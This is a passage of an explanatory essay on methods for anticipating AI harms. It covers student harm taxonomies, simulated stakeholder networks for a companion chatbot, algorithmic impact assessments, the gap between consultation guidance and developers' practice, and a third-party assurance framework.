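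The students often chose two harms that a development team would probably have thought of anyway, worse health for patients and lost opportunities for job applicants. A few choices were more specific. For example, when a hiring system's data underrepresented some groups, students tended to say that this made those groups invisible. Such results could help a team decide which flaws in its data to fix first.

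The researchers' list left out harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage, because these are hard to trace to particular design decisions. Students also occasionally chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios without violence, and two of these odd choices passed the researchers' test for notable patterns. The researchers acknowledge that students' impressions cannot replace the knowledge of people who hold these roles. *ECHO* therefore organises harms that experts have already named, and has not been shown to uncover ones nobody had imagined.

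In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs used a language model to simulate people missing from the design process for a companion chatbot. Starting from a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, they had the model name other people the chatbot might affect, then repeated the question for each new role. The model then played all these roles, passing ideas between them through a network. The researchers prioritized risks raised by roles that connected otherwise separate groups. For instance, a simulated parent suggested that a child might rely on the chatbot so heavily that their social life suffered.

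Expert raters considered the simulation's most striking idea highly original, although researchers had already written about the problem. The problem was known, but OpenAI had no release test for it in April 2025.

The originality scores would also have missed any risk that only the simulated people raised. Raters scored 244 risks that human practitioners had listed in workshops, and the researchers then matched the AI's suggestions to that list and used only the matches. These covered 108 of the 244 risks, and the other 136 resembled nothing the AI methods had produced.

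A second experiment provides better evidence. Forty young people, most of them frequent chatbot users and from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Thirteen participants said technology had already harmed them, so the experiment was closer to a workshop with affected people than the student survey was. Five teams started from a report of the practitioners' risks and six from a report of the simulated ones. Each team listed the consequences of companion chatbots, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on.

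| Average risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from simulated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the simulated risks listed more than twice as many social, economic and environmental harms as teams without them, but slightly fewer privacy and security harms. There were only eleven teams, and a longer list is not necessarily better, but the starting material seems to have influenced which harms people noticed.

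Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated people may be caricatures of marginalised groups. They want organisers to use the method before a real workshop, partly to decide whom to invite, and say its results "must not be submitted to auditors or regulators as a substitute" for evidence from real people. That warning matters because a company in a hurry could be tempted to do so.

### When an impact stands in for a harm

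In an impact assessment, an organisation predicts the effects of a project, usually before going ahead, and explains how it will reduce the bad ones. Governments have long required them for projects such as dams and motorways, and European law now provides for them in some uses of personal data and AI.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued that an impact is only a proxy for the harm people suffer, because it is what an institution has agreed to measure and take responsibility for. They worried that assessments of AI would settle on impacts that organisations find easy to understand but that are far removed from what people experience. California's environmental reviews had this problem when they counted delays to cars as an impact.

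Suppose a city council requires an assessment of the landlord's software for sorting repair requests. The supplier checks whether the software predicts second visits equally well for tenants of every background, finds almost no difference, and files a reassuring report. A tenant who has given up ringing about mould still has it, and she may now find it harder to get anyone's attention because the council has the supplier's report that the software treats tenants equally.

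Metcalf and his co-authors recommended keeping impact assessments but defining impacts as close to the actual harms as possible, drawing on affected communities as well as several kinds of expert, and being clear about who can demand changes. Regulators need something they can check, and California's later measure, miles driven, was a better proxy. An assessment can reveal unmeasured harms if it measures the right thing, and unreported ones if somebody has to publish it.

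### Consultation after the decision

Affected people could help choose the right thing to measure, but companies seldom ask them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares guidance on consultation with what developers do. It covers 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended consultation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions.

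The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking each about a particular system, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for consulting people was to understand their needs, which 58 per cent chose. Only 11 per cent wanted to give affected people a say. Although 28 per cent thought their system affected the general public, 4 per cent had involved the public, so at most about one in seven of these systems had any public involvement. The gap was slightly smaller for people who were affected but did not use the system, with 32 per cent saying their system affected such people and 11 per cent having involved them.

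The researchers recruited most respondents through a website for paid research participants and could not select AI specialists directly. The sample was also mostly male and British. The advertisement mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject, and a more typical group might report even less consultation.

The greater problem was that companies mostly consulted outsiders late, by having them try a prototype or test how easy the product was to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. In nearly every case their own managers or the client's had set the purpose, and only three interviewees had consulted outsiders about whether it was worth pursuing.

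If the landlord held a meeting on these terms, tenants could ask for larger buttons in the reporting app and the supplier could enlarge them, but nobody would ask whether the landlord should hire two more plumbers instead. The design tools have the same limitation. Farsight starts when somebody is already writing a prompt, *ECHO* presents people with a hiring or diagnosis system that already exists, and the simulated stakeholders discuss a chatbot that somebody has decided to build. One Farsight participant did say that, after seeing the harms, they would reconsider whether to continue, but the option not to build came up only by chance.

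Consulting people earlier is also difficult, and Boyarskaya and her co-authors quote the technology scholar David Collingridge on why: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Tenants can easily criticise an app on a phone, but they will find it harder to predict how a repair system will affect them in three years. They may also disagree with one another, or accept the developer's account of the problem, as Cincinnati's voters accepted the motorists' account in 1923. Consultation can give a company knowledge it lacks, but people still have to choose whose problem comes first.

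Commercial interests explain much of what the interviewees described. Eight of the ten said consultation could produce findings that conflicted with their company's interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the bad publicity. This person also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Better tools for imagining harm would not have helped in this case, because someone inside the company had already identified the risks. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest that the law should require companies to report, at the very start, how they chose a system's purpose and which affected people helped to choose it.

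### Reviewing the choice of problem

Outside reviewers could also examine how a company chose the problem its AI system is meant to solve. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review modelled on business accounting, in which independent professionals assess both how an organisation built a system and how well it works. The review begins before there is any data or model. Reviewers ask which problem the system is meant to solve and whether using AI is better than leaving things as they are, then examine the problem formulation.

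The reviewers interview people ranging from executives to those the system affects, and they collect documents and code. They rate each stage on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and for the results. The report ends with recommendations and an overall grade, the lowest of which is for organisations that did not provide enough access for a review.

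A reviewer who examined the problem formulation would have had to ask what the hospital risk score predicted, and would have learned that it predicted medical bills. Whether the reviewer would have objected depends on the criteria. Under one of the published criteria, a system gets the top rating if it "aligns with existing best practices and fits into the business model". The hospital score would have done well on that criterion, since its main competitors also predicted cost. Reviewers who share the industry's frame may approve a problem formulation that outsiders would question.

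The researchers tried the framework on a private company's tool for labelling documents and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. They report early evidence that the framework is usable and can identify problems specific to a system. But the company had already retired its tool and the agency was testing its system, so neither review could influence the original choice of problem. The researchers interviewed 11 people involved with the two systems, including three who used the housing system, but nobody who was seeking housing, although the framework lists affected communities among the people to interview.

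Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say that a proper test would follow organisations over several years and compare this review with other approaches. Because the review covers the whole process, it could in principle address unimagined, unmeasured and unreported harms. But it requires companies to agree to it and open their files, and those that most need it may be the least willing.

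### Why developers need some frame

Developers cannot test for everything. The 42 people in the Farsight study produced 989 harms, some of them duplicates, for four simple features. A tester who spent one working day on each would need more than four years. Kallina and colleagues concede that it is rarely feasible to involve everyone a system affects, and they leave the question of when involvement matters most to future research. Teams also need some frame to decide which harms to start with. Waymo, for example, has a good crash record because it concentrated on crashes.

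Even a longer list of risks has to be cut down, and the method affects which risks remain. When Zhou and his co-authors ranked risks by how well connected the simulated people were, familiar ones such as data leaks tended to come out on top. When they favoured people who linked separate groups, less obvious risks moved up, including dependence on the chatbot. The first list scored higher for overall quality and the second for originality. The researchers call this choice normative, meaning it depends on what people value, and outsiders cannot see that judgement if a company keeps its ranking private.

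The reply is strongest for harms that nobody could reasonably have expected or that would take years to study. It is weaker when a harm would be easy to count and someone has already asked for the figures, as San Francisco's transport agencies did about blocked streets.
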